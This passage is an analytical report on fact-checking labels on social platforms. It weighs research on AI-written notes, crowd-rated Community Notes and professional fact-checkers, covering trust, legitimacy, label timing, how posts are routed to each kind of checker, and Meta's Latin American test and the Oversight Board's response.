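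**Provisional labels.** A platform could mark a post as under review, then replace or remove the mark once it has a verdict. The studies of spread measured only approved notes, so they don't show whether readers would take a provisional label seriously or mistake it for a verdict. The false draft note about the Boston protest video shows the risk of labeling too early. CJR reports that the AI writer eventually corrected the note, but too late to stop a screenshot of it from spreading. A provisional label is safer if it identifies what is unknown without suggesting an answer, for example "The date of this video is unconfirmed".

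A platform could recommend a doubted post less often until the post has a verdict. If this only delayed views, so that half of the remaining views took 10 hours to arrive instead of 5, a label added at 15 hours would reach the last 35% of views instead of the last 12.5%. If it prevented those views, it would reduce the spread of true and false posts alike. Grok judged about half of the doubted posts in Wack and Warren's sample to be true, so slowing every doubted post would hold back about as many true posts as false ones. Slowing makes more sense for posts that are spreading unusually fast and could cause serious harm, with a time limit so that a stalled review doesn't slow a post indefinitely.

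**Notifying people who saw a false post** is the only option that helps those who have already read it. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that the average noted post had about 1,670 reposts and 1.7 million views before its note appeared, while the note prevented 259 reposts and 160,000 views. Notifying everyone who had reposted it would therefore reach several times as many people as the number of reposts the note prevented. The nearest evidence on how they might react comes from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, who found that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds that the post's author deleted it. People who only reposted it have less reputation at stake and may ignore a notice.

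A notice can also wait until the verdict is well supported, since it doesn't have to appear while the post is still spreading. It may even be better than a visible label on an old post. In the slowest quarter of Slaughter and colleagues' sample, where notes took more than 47 hours to appear, posts then received 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies than expected without a note. This suggests that some late notes drew new attention to posts most people had stopped reading.

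## Which labels people accept

Even a label that appears early has to convince readers. Researchers use "trust" to mean three things: which source people say they prefer, whether they accept a decision they disagree with, and whether a label changes what they believe or share. Results on these measures often conflict. In a survey from the summer of 2023, Americans rated a computer algorithm only slightly above a coin flip as a way to judge whether posts are misleading. In a May 2023 experiment, warnings credited to an AI reduced trust in false posts at least as much as warnings credited to fact-checkers.

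The date of a study matters for any finding about automated labels. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and X users could not ask Grok about a post until March 2025. Much of the evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, when few people had ever asked a chatbot to check a claim.

### Preferred sources

*Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) surveyed 1,003 American adults in March 2022. Respondents saw an example of a fact-checking label, then rated the effectiveness of labels from four sources and their own confidence in them. On a seven-point scale, professional fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news organisations 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. Fact-checkers scored statistically significantly higher than algorithms and users, but not news organisations. The difference between algorithms and users was not significant either.

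These gaps are small. The source of a label explained about 1% of the variation in ratings, while respondents' party explained about 6%, because Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats. People who trusted the news media also rated every kind of label higher, including labels from algorithms. The survey therefore seems to have measured a general attitude to fact-checking more than opinions about each source. Differences this small are weak support for Jia and Lee's advice that platforms not rely too much on algorithms and crowds. Most respondents in 2022 probably took "algorithm" to mean a hidden program that attaches warnings, not an assistant that answers questions and gives reasons.

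Two experiments published in 2026 tested AI fact-checkers more directly. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) showed 480 people fact-checks credited to a human, to an AI, or to both together. Checks credited to AI alone made people think more of the objectivity and precision of machines, but people rated them lower in quality than human checks and viewed them more negatively. Crediting a check to a human and an AI together raised its perceived quality. This is encouraging for AI-written notes that human raters approve, although the experiment measured opinions of the checks, not whether they corrected anyone's beliefs.

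Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, gave 291 American adults either a human or an AI fact-checker. The checker judged stories by their evidence, by telltale features of fake news, or by an unexplained method. People trusted the AI checker more if they believed machines are more objective and precise than people, and less if they believed machines lack human judgment. They understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was also more likely to remind them that a machine lacks judgment. With about 50 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between human and AI checkers.

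### Accepting an unwelcome decision

A source of fact-checking labels has legitimacy if people accept its right to decide even when they think it decided wrongly. Preference surveys don't measure legitimacy, which matters most for political labels because they usually disappoint one side.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 93 American Facebook users judged decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers used nine posts on which people disagreed strongly, including three that were possible misinformation. They randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions, such as whether the decision-maker was fair and should have the authority to decide, and their answers gave a legitimacy score with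 a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Agreement with the decision mattered far more, with scores differing by about 7.4 points between people who disagreed most and those who agreed most. A platform that changes who decides can therefore expect only a modest gain in acceptance among people who think the verdict is wrong. The study is small, predates ChatGPT and concerns removal, which people may resist more than a label.

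*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) removed the influence of agreement by asking everyone to imagine that they disagreed. In July and August 2023, 3,000 Americans each rated 20 hypothetical panels that decide whether posts are "harmfully misleading". Unless otherwise noted, the panels in the table have three members who don't discuss the posts.

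| Who decides | Average legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, with discussion | 4.3 |
| 30 laypeople representing the country, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.2 |
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Laypeople representing the country | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
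| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |

A lay jury became more acceptable when it had 30 members instead of three, when jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the post. Increasing the jury to 3,000 did not make it more acceptable still. Republicans rated the best lay jury above the best expert panel, and Democrats did the reverse. Without these features, however, even Republicans rated experts above laypeople, which counts against the idea that conservatives reject expertise itself.

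The features that make a panel acceptable to people do not always make it more accurate. In La Barbera and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed most with experts at 8 to 10 raters, so paying for 30 would mostly increase acceptance. Discussion could even make a panel less accurate if jurors adopt one another's mistakes.

The survey doesn't amount to public approval of Community Notes either. Note raters choose their own posts and take no knowledge test, and users of the platform made the least popular of the lay juries. The requirement for agreement across viewpoints does resemble political balance, which people liked. Martel thinks people are likely to trust notes if the process is transparent and reasonable, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

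The low score for algorithms is good evidence that people don't want an unexplained program to have the final say, but weak evidence of how they would view an AI that gives reasons and sources. Respondents read only the words "computer algorithm", with no example of an algorithm's work, a few months after ChatGPT became widely known.

### Effects on belief and sharing

People who say they distrust a source may still act on its warnings. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants, who saw either no warnings or warnings on most of the false headlines. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. If 40% of people would believe a false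 headline without a warning, these figures imply about 29% would believe it with one, or 35% if they all strongly distrusted fact-checkers.

According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggest two explanations. People may doubt fact-checkers in general but believe a particular warning, or they may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. The second explanation fits the results for the most distrustful group, whose willingness to share fell more than their belief.

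*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) tested whether people trust community notes because other users wrote them or because the notes give reasons. The study showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans, balanced between supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. One group saw no labels. For the others, every misleading post carried a flag from experts, a flag from other users, or a real note from X that explained the problem. Participants then rated how much they trusted the label.

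| | Flag without explanation | Note with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 59% | Not tested |
| Other users | 57% | 63% |

Changing the source of an unexplained flag from users to experts raised trust by only 1.3 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between people and posts. To isolate the effect of an explanation, the researchers ran another experiment with 675 people in which some notes also carried the users' flag. The flag and note together raised trust by about 5.4 points compared with the flag alone, four times the effect of changing the source. The explanation raised trust more among Trump supporters (6.7 points) than among Biden supporters (3.5 points).

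The higher trust in notes is therefore no reason to prefer users to professionals. The experiment did not test a note with the same text credited to experts. If experts kept their small advantage, such a note would score about 64%, slightly above the users' note. The experiment also compared a minimal expert label with some of the crowd's best notes, which had already won approval from both sides on X.

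In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) changed only who issued the warnings. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, four of them false. The false posts had either no warning or a warning from an AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. Participants rated how much they trusted each post, and Horne converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1.

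Warnings reduced trust in false posts by 0.16 when they came from an AI, 0.13 from fact-checkers, 0.12 from other users and 0.11 from the platform. The differences between sources were small and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Warnings from the AI, fact-checkers and the platform each reduced willingness to share by about 0.07, while the effect of other users' warnings was smaller and not clearly different from zero.

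Only weeks later, Martel and colleagues' respondents put algorithms far below fact-checkers. The two results are compatible because the questions were so different. Someone can object to giving a machine authority over a decision they dislike, yet still take its warning as a sign that a post may be false. A platform that chose its label source based on a preference survey could easily lose speed or coverage while making its labels little more effective.

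### AI labels and accusations of bias

A common argument for AI fact-checking is that people can't accuse a machine of taking sides, and Pan and colleagues' participants partly agreed. When asked which of the four decision-makers was most impartial, 51% chose the algorithm and 28% the expert panel. Those who chose the algorithm most often said that it has no beliefs or agenda of its own. But 34% named the algorithm as the least trustworthy, usually because they thought it lacks human understanding or performs badly. Another common worry was that the platform could program its own biases into it. The algorithm's apparent impartiality did little for its legitimacy because people also doubted its competence.

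Horne's results support the argument better. Among people who distrusted news organisations, the AI's warning had more than twice the effect of the fact-checkers' or other users' warnings, and the platform's warning had no significant effect. The AI's warning had no advantage among people who trusted news organisations. Political leaning made no reliable difference, so distrust of the media seems to explain the pattern better.

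For *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed and analysed the behaviour of 1,209. In the feed, fictional users endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Labels credited to AI, Community Notes or independent fact-checkers reduced engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%, a relative drop of about 3%. The AI labels reduced engagement most, while the fact-checkers' labels had no reliable effect.

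This looks inconsistent with Martel and Rand's finding that fact-checkers' warnings affect even people who distrust them. But Hegemann counted reactions and comments as well as reposts, and a comment may dispute a post. Republicans may also resist corrections of Trump more than corrections of ordinary false headlines. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but did not test this. In a 2020 study that Hegemann cites, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed as people became used to AI.

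Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that political bias can still affect how people respond to an AI correction. In studies run in 2023, participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought Kentucky's violent crime rate to its lowest in 50 years, then a correction from an automated fact-checker. In one study, 302 people expected such a checker to be 70% accurate on average, but their estimates varied widely. Conservatives and opponents of gun control expected lower accuracy before they had seen any correction.

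In the other study, 1,072 people read that the checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Those who read the higher figure believed the false claim less after the correction, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Supporters of gun control, whose views the claim supported, still believed it more than opponents did, but this difference was about a third smaller among people told the checker was 97% accurate. Everyone had also read that a non-partisan group funded the checker, yet participants still considered it somewhat biased, rating its bias at 3.5 and 3.3 in the two studies on a scale from 1 to 7.

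AI labels may thus have an advantage among people who distrust journalists, but this advantage probably depends on which AI they have in mind. Horne's warnings came from an unnamed tool, whereas Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to the fact-checks that Renault and colleagues credited to Grok.

### Wrong and uncertain AI verdicts

Horne, Martel and Rand, and Drolsbach and colleagues all studied correct warnings. Real labels are sometimes wrong, and a wrong label does more harm when people accept it. If wrong labels change beliefs as much as correct ones, a labeller with a precision below 50% misleads people more often than it corrects them. The labeller in the earlier example had a precision of 15%, so it would do more harm as trust in it grew.

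DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, measured this harm. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw fact-checks of the headlines that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in early 2023. These fact-checks correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and were uncertain about the other two. They labeled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, labeled 4 as false and were uncertain about 13.

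Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.8 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines for which it gave uncertain answers rose by 9.1 points. In a separate group tested in 2024, human-written checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

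The difference in results between the human and ChatGPT checks mainly reflects accuracy and clarity. The human checks opened with a clear and correct verdict, while ChatGPT hedged on most of the true headlines. The result doesn't show that readers prefer human checkers, because the researchers didn't tell the group that saw the human checks who had written them. A current model with web search would confirm many more true headlines, so the average result is out of date. The harm from wrong verdicts is a more lasting concern, although the estimates depend on very few headlines.

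If an automated fact-checker labels a false post "I'm not sure", readers may take the label as a sign that the post could be true. When the model abstains, it may be safer to attach no label, or to state exactly what is unknown, as provisional labels do.

Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when the answer correctly called them false. They may have already believed those headlines before they looked, so the answers may not have caused the belief. People also choose whether to ask Grok about a post, so many who get a correct answer may have already made up their minds.

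### Posts without a label

Labels can also affect posts that don't have them. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes an experiment in which Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some headlines in a list, and readers assumed the others were accurate. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* explains that a missing warning is ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody has checked the headline or that someone checked it and found it true.

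Drolsbach and colleagues found the same effect. When misleading posts carried expert flags, people rated unlabelled true posts 5.2 percentage points less misleading than the control group did. With notes, the difference was 3.2 points. Since the unlabelled posts were true, these changes made people's judgments more accurate. Notes helped people recognise misleading posts more than expert flags did (9.6 points against 7.1), but the flags' larger effect on true posts offset most of that advantage, so the two kinds of label improved judgment about equally across all posts.

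On a real platform most false posts have no label, and they could gain credibility too. Suppose they gained as much as the unlabelled true posts in the experiment. If labels covered a share *c* of the false posts, notes would reduce belief in false posts overall only if

9.6*c* > 3.2(1 − *c*),

which requires coverage above 25%. With expert flags, the threshold would be 42%. In Wack and Warren's sample, X had displayed notes on at most about 10% of the posts that Grok judged false.

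The real effect is probably much smaller than the calculated one. Half of the posts in the experiment carried a label, so participants had good reason to think that someone had checked everything, while a user who sees one note in several hundred posts has little reason to think so. The calculation is more relevant to a page where labels are common, such as a list of search results or a feed during an election.

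Labels and fact-checks can also have the opposite effect, making people more suspicious of true information as well as false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could all do this in survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The two effects may occur in different situations. A warning on one item in a list prompts people to compare it with the items around it, while a general reminder that misinformation is common gives them a reason to doubt everything. No single correction for the effect on unlabelled posts will therefore suit every design.

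A platform could reduce the ambiguity by also marking some posts that someone has checked and found accurate. DeVerna and colleagues found that willingness to share true headlines rose by 11 percentage points when ChatGPT correctly confirmed them. Community Notes can't currently mark posts as accurate.

### What a designer can control

In Pan and colleagues' study, users' agreement with a verdict had the largest effect on legitimacy. Platforms can't ensure agreement, but they can control how they present and review verdicts. The evidence is strongest for including an explanation, and adding a plain verdict may help a little more. In Drolsbach and colleagues' further experiment, notes that also carried a warning flag improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones by 1.7 percentage points. The flag left average trust unchanged, but raised it by 2.5 points among Trump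 supporters and lowered it by 2.6 points among Biden supporters. Platforms can test notes with and without the flag on their own users.

The effect of sources is harder to isolate because the notes in that experiment included an explanation and often a link, and either could have produced the gain. Links are worth including even if they persuade nobody, because they let doubtful readers check the label and reviewers find its mistakes.

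An appeal gives people who disagree with a verdict an alternative to rejecting the whole system. In Pan and colleagues' study, some of the participants who trusted the algorithm most did so on condition that people could check its decisions or hear appeals. This suggests that some people want appeals, but it doesn't show what appeals achieve. The participants were also all bystanders, and people whose own posts are labelled have more at stake, particularly if the label reduces their reach. A platform could test the effect of appeals by offering a human review to some of these people and comparing how often those with and without the offer delete the post, complain or repeat the claim.

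A label should disclose who wrote it, who approved it and who runs any AI involved. Readers can't tell from the words "Community Note" that X's own AI drafted the text and that volunteers approved it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that readers might think well of such a note if they knew both facts. But in Martel and colleagues' survey, the head of the company scored no better than a coin flip. Readers might therefore object to the company's part in the note, which gives the platform a reason not to disclose it.

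Publishing an accuracy figure involves a similar conflict. The correction was more effective when Amaddio and colleagues gave the accuracy as 97%, but few automated checkers could honestly report that figure for contested claims. GPT-5.4 with web search reached 77% in Wang and colleagues' test, which is closer to the 67% that left people freer to keep believing what suited them. A platform can be honest and lose less of the correction's effect by giving separate figures for different kinds of claims, such as breaking news and old rumours.

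## Dividing the work among models, crowds and professionals

A platform could use different kinds of labels for different posts, letting users approve notes on simple claims and saving professionals for claims that need an investigation. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) proposes such a system, based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers. Users flag posts, and an AI model sorts them. Contributors write notes on the simpler ones with AI help, while professionals investigate claims that are complex, highly contested or potentially harmful. Contributors can also pass a post to the professionals if it turns out to be harder than it looked.

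The interviewees have a financial stake in this design. They all worked for signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code. The network's members get about a third of their revenue from Meta on average, and Community Notes threaten that income. Bozkurt and colleagues also recommend that platforms support fact-checkers financially. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, when X had barely begun to admit AI note writers, so the interviewees' opinions of them were mostly predictions. The proposed design is a reasonable starting point, but the study didn't test whether it works better than notes alone.

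### Routing a post

A review could start when users request a note or ask an AI assistant whether a post is true, or when a post spreads unusually fast. These signals miss false posts that nobody doubts, so the platform should also review a small random sample of the remaining posts.

The platform then needs to find out whether the claim is new, because reusing a finished check saves the most work. For new claims, likely harm should count for more than reach. A false evacuation order with 5,000 views may deserve a professional's time before a celebrity rumour with 500,000 views. Whether a claim is politically contentious mainly affects who should approve the label, since raters can block a correct note that one side dislikes.

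| Type of post | First step | Who approves a public label |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a checked claim | Software finds the earlier check | A person confirms the match, except for exact copies |
| New, easy to verify, little harm | A person or AI drafts a note | Raters with different viewpoints |
| New and politically contested | A professional gathers evidence for a note | Raters first, then the professional if they can't agree |
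| New and potentially dangerous | A professional investigates at once | The professional and a second editor |
| New, harmless, few viewers | AI answers anyone who asks | Nobody, because the post gets no label |

Bozkurt and colleagues' model sends contested and dangerous claims to the same place, but the two kinds of claim need different treatment. A fake cancer cure can be dangerous without dividing the parties. A false claim by a politician needs a label that the politician's supporters might accept. In Hegemann's experiment, fact-checkers' labels had no reliable effect on Republicans' engagement with Trump's false statements. For such claims, raters should therefore get the first chance to approve a note based on the professional's evidence. If they disagree after a fixed time, the platform can show the fact-check under the professional's name.

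Meta's system does little of this routing. Meta told the Oversight Board that it orders notes awaiting ratings by how recent the post is and how many views it has, and gives more prominence to notes that already score well. It doesn't consider the type of content and has no way to mark a post as a priority. A harmless rumour with a million views can therefore get raters' attention before a dangerous one with 50,000.

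### Publishing and appeals

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers get a "fast lane" in Community Notes. The platform could approve their notes automatically, give their ratings more weight, or have them check one another's notes.

Giving extra weight to fact-checkers' ratings would help notes that have too few ratings, but it would do little for notes that divide raters politically. In the earlier example of X's scoring model, a note that four of five raters on each side found helpful scored only 0.32 because it had ten ratings. Suppose a fact-checker in the middle of the viewpoint scale also rates it helpful, and this rating counts as five. The score rises to 0.42, enough to pass the display threshold of 0.40. With the same added rating, the note that all 32 raters on one side liked and all 8 on the other side rejected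 would rise only from 0.24 to 0.31 and stay hidden.

Automatic approval would display both notes without any agreement between the two sides. Calling them community notes would mislead readers about who approved them.

Users can appeal a fact-checker's rating, but they couldn't appeal a note when the Board published its opinion in March 2026. Meta now lets a post's author ask for different contributors to review a note. These contributors judge again whether the note is helpful, but they aren't required to check its facts. A better appeal would have someone who wasn't involved in the original label examine the evidence.

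If claim matching has copied a wrong verdict to hundreds of posts, a successful appeal should correct all of them. The correction should also reach people who saw the mistake. When a note appears, Meta already notifies users who reposted or commented on the post, or who rated or requested a note. It could use the same system to tell them that a note was wrong. People harmed by a false post also need a way to appeal when the platform decides not to label it.

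### Evidence for combined systems

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025, 13 of them on Community Notes or its predecessor, Birdwatch. It rated the evidence on trust, scalability and impact, and found that neither professionals nor communities did well on all three.

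| | Professionals | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Moderate | Moderate |
| Scalability | Low to moderate | High |
| Impact on beliefs and sharing | Moderate | Moderate |

The clearest difference among professional, crowdsourced and AI fact-checks is in scale. The review describes professionals as more trusted, but its own overall ratings don't show this. In one included study, 859 Americans found professional fact-checkers about as credible as community notes and AI fact-checks, and the professionals' checks and the notes reduced misinformation by similar amounts.

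The review's three measures don't include accuracy, and it lists the finding that 97% of vaccine notes were accurate under scalability, where it doesn't belong. It also seems to misdescribe La Barbera and colleagues' experiment as an analysis of notes on X, when the experiment had paid workers rate PolitiFact statements. More than half of the studies come from North America. The review left out automated detection and lay panels, so it can't show how models would fit into a combined system.

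Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend combining community and professional fact-checking. Of the 21 studies they cover, seven examined professionals, nine communities, and five compared the two. They have no separate category for combined systems, so their recommendation is inferred from what each method does well alone. A combined system could also have the delays of both.

Some studies have directly tested combinations of AI and crowds. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a small 2025 experiment by De and others, in which people rated AI summaries of several contributors' notes as more helpful than the best existing note. X's AI note writers are a much larger test, and Li and Bakker found that the AI notes scored slightly higher than human ones among people who had rated both. But these tests measured helpfulness and gave professionals no formal role. Cofacts comes closer to including them, since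 its volunteers often answered by linking to a professional check, but it wasn't designed as an experiment. A stronger test would randomly assign flagged posts to notes alone or to notes with professional support, then compare accuracy, delay and later sharing.

### Three routing rules for 10,000 posts

Suppose users flag 10,000 posts. Of these, 4,000 contain claims that someone has already checked, 5,000 contain new but routine claims, and 1,000 contain new claims with high stakes. Half the posts in each group are false. The first percentage in each cell is the share of false posts that get a label, and the second is the share of true posts that get one by mistake. All the rates are illustrative.

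| Group | Model alone | AI notes approved by raters | People using professional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 on checked claims | 90% / 5% | 20% / 1% | 90% / 1% |
| 5,000 new, routine | 80% / 20% | 20% / 1% | Not used |
| 1,000 new, high stakes | 65% / 35% | 10% / 1% | 90% / 2% |

R Street assumes that each rating takes 1.5 minutes. Each displayed AI note requires 304 ratings, or 7.6 hours of volunteers' time. Each displayed human-written note requires 908 ratings, or 22.7 hours, nearly twice the 12 hours assumed earlier for a professional check. Notes are still cheap for the platform because nobody pays the raters.

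The example also assumes that the 1,000 high-stakes posts contain only 100 different claims, so professionals need to make 100 checks. People then take 30 seconds per post to confirm whether a check applies.

| Routing rule | Human hours | False posts left unlabelled | True posts labelled by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels everything | 0 | 875 | 775 |
| Raters approve every label | 7,600 | 4,050 | 50 |
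| Checked claims to matching, routine ones to raters, high-stakes ones to professionals | 5,200 | 2,250 | 55 |

Routing takes fewer hours and leaves far fewer false posts unlabelled than sending everything to raters. About 4,000 of its 5,200 hours are volunteers' time. The saving depends on high-stakes posts repeating the same claims. If each contained a different claim, the total would rise to about 16,000 hours.

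The model alone makes the fewest errors overall, 1,650 compared with 2,305 under routing, but it wrongly labels 14 times as many true posts as routing does. Routing is the better choice only if a wrong label does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a missed false post. That is likely if labels reduce a post's reach, but less likely if they only add a link. On the high-stakes posts, routing leaves 60 errors and the model alone leaves 350.

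Routing depends on how accurately the AI sorts posts. If the AI sent a fifth of the high-stakes posts to raters by mistake, the number of false high-stakes posts without a label would rise from 50 to 130. Nobody would notice unless the platform checked a random sample from each route. The example also does not account for delay, and a dangerous claim may need a provisional label while a professional checks it.

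### Dependence on professional work

Professionals may also matter to labels that they don't write. The argument has four premises:

1. Notes and automated verdicts need evidence that someone has published.
2. For some claims, this evidence comes mainly from fact-checkers and reporters.
3. If platforms replace fact-checkers with notes, fact-checkers will publish less.
4. Other sources won't fill the gap.

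If all four are true, replacing professionals will make the replacements worse.

The first premise is true of most claims, although a contributor can sometimes expose a fake by examining the picture. The best evidence for the second comes from *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes on X. At least 5% of all the notes cited a professional fact-checker; the share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Notes on health and science, and on claims tied to broader narratives or conspiracy theories, were especially likely to cite one.

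About 93% of helpful notes had no link to a fact-checking source, so Borenstein and colleagues' conclusion that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking is too strong for notes in general. Counting links misses contributors who read a fact-check and then cite its sources, but notes probably depend more on ordinary reporting. An earlier study that Borenstein and colleagues cite found that 55% of links in notes went to news websites. R Street found that AI writers also relied on news and fact-checking organisations, including Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact.

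The third premise is plausible because Meta's programme provides so much of fact-checkers' income and because the number of active projects has already fallen. The premise applies less to news organisations, since most of their reporting doesn't depend on that programme.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because models can consult primary records directly. A model that finds the table of congressional salaries can use it, instead of PolitiFact, to show that there was no pay rise. In R Street's data, notes disputing factual claims cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times, and AI writers cited them at a higher rate than people did. OpenFC reached 75.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC with fact-checking websites blocked, whereas the older models in DeVerna and colleagues' study did best when given PolitiFact's verdicts.

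But a record has to exist and be accessible. Those 3,500 citations are less than 1% of the roughly 600,000 links in R Street's data, though courts and other agencies also publish records. DiResta's AI writer couldn't open many local election websites. If a rumour is about a broken machine at one polling station, there may be no record until someone calls the station. An AI agent could send an email or file a records request, but it would still have to wait for an answer.

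The argument is therefore strong for new events and for places with little reporting or public data, but weak for claims that published statistics can settle. It is a reason to keep paying for original investigation, which a platform could do even if professionals no longer decided which posts get labels.

### Meta's plan and the Oversight Board's request

Meta hopes that notes will become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts and make its fact-checking programme unnecessary. It argues that contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which its fact-checkers could not rate, that notes carry no penalties, and that bridging should reduce bias. According to CIVICUS, Meta also reported that more than 200 million people saw at least one note in July 2026. In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta says it will still remove misinformation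 likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes.

On 10 September 2026, the day after Meta announced the Latin American test, the Oversight Board urged it not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for fact-checking". According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the Board argued that notes often rely on fact-checks and could contribute to real-world harm. In March it had advised against introducing notes where there is a crisis or protracted conflict, and against an early launch in repressive countries or those with a history of organised disinformation. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes the International Fact-Checking Network's objection that Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela, which are among the 16 test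 countries, fit these descriptions.

The Board doesn't oppose notes, and its March opinion said they could improve online discussion. The opinion also acknowledged that fact-checkers never review most posts in their queue. But it didn't compare notes with fact-checking, and its case rests on likely risks and on evidence from X. Many of those who agree with the Board have money at stake. LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 organisations in 21 countries, welcomes notes as a complement to fact-checking but not as a substitute. The global news director of AFP, a news agency that is one of Meta's paid partners, made the same argument to the Buenos Aires Times.

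Most of Meta's arguments support adding notes but don't require dropping fact-checkers. If the problem is that fact-checks carry penalties, Meta could end the penalties and keep the checks. Replacing fact-checkers with notes would also leave many false posts unlabeled, judging by the United States, where only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP debunked had a note. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to admit AI note writers, which write about half of the notes displayed on X, so its notes will depend much more on volunteers than X's do.

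The Latin American test could provide better evidence than either side has now, because both systems are running at once and Meta can compare them on the same posts. The comparison would still make notes look more effective than they would be alone, because contributors can use fact-checks that may disappear once the programme ends.

### Figures an auditor should ask for

The Oversight Board wants Meta to publish at least what X does, including the text of all notes, their ratings and status history, and users' requests for notes. These data would let outsiders study the notes, but not the posts that never received one. An auditor should also ask for:

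- **Coverage:** the share of false posts that got a label, estimated from random samples of flagged and unflagged posts, with figures for each language and for dangerous claims.
- **Accuracy:** precision and the false-alarm rate for each route, judged by several independent checkers, with the rate at which those checkers agreed.
- **Sorting errors:** how often the AI sent a high-stakes post down the wrong route.
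- **Delay:** the median and 90th-percentile time from publication to label, and the share of a post's views that came before it.
- **Unpublished notes:** how many failed because of too few ratings, how many because raters split, and how many of each were accurate.
- **Authorship:** the share of displayed labels written by the platform's own AI, by other automated accounts and by the most active 1% of people.
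- **Sources:** the share of labels that cite professional checks, news reports or primary records.
- **Human work:** paid and volunteer hours for each displayed label.
- **Appeals:** how many people appealed, how many succeeded, how long it took, and how many copies of each wrong label the platform corrected.
- **Effect:** the change in later views and shares compared with similar posts that had no label, ideally from an experiment that delays some low-risk labels at random.
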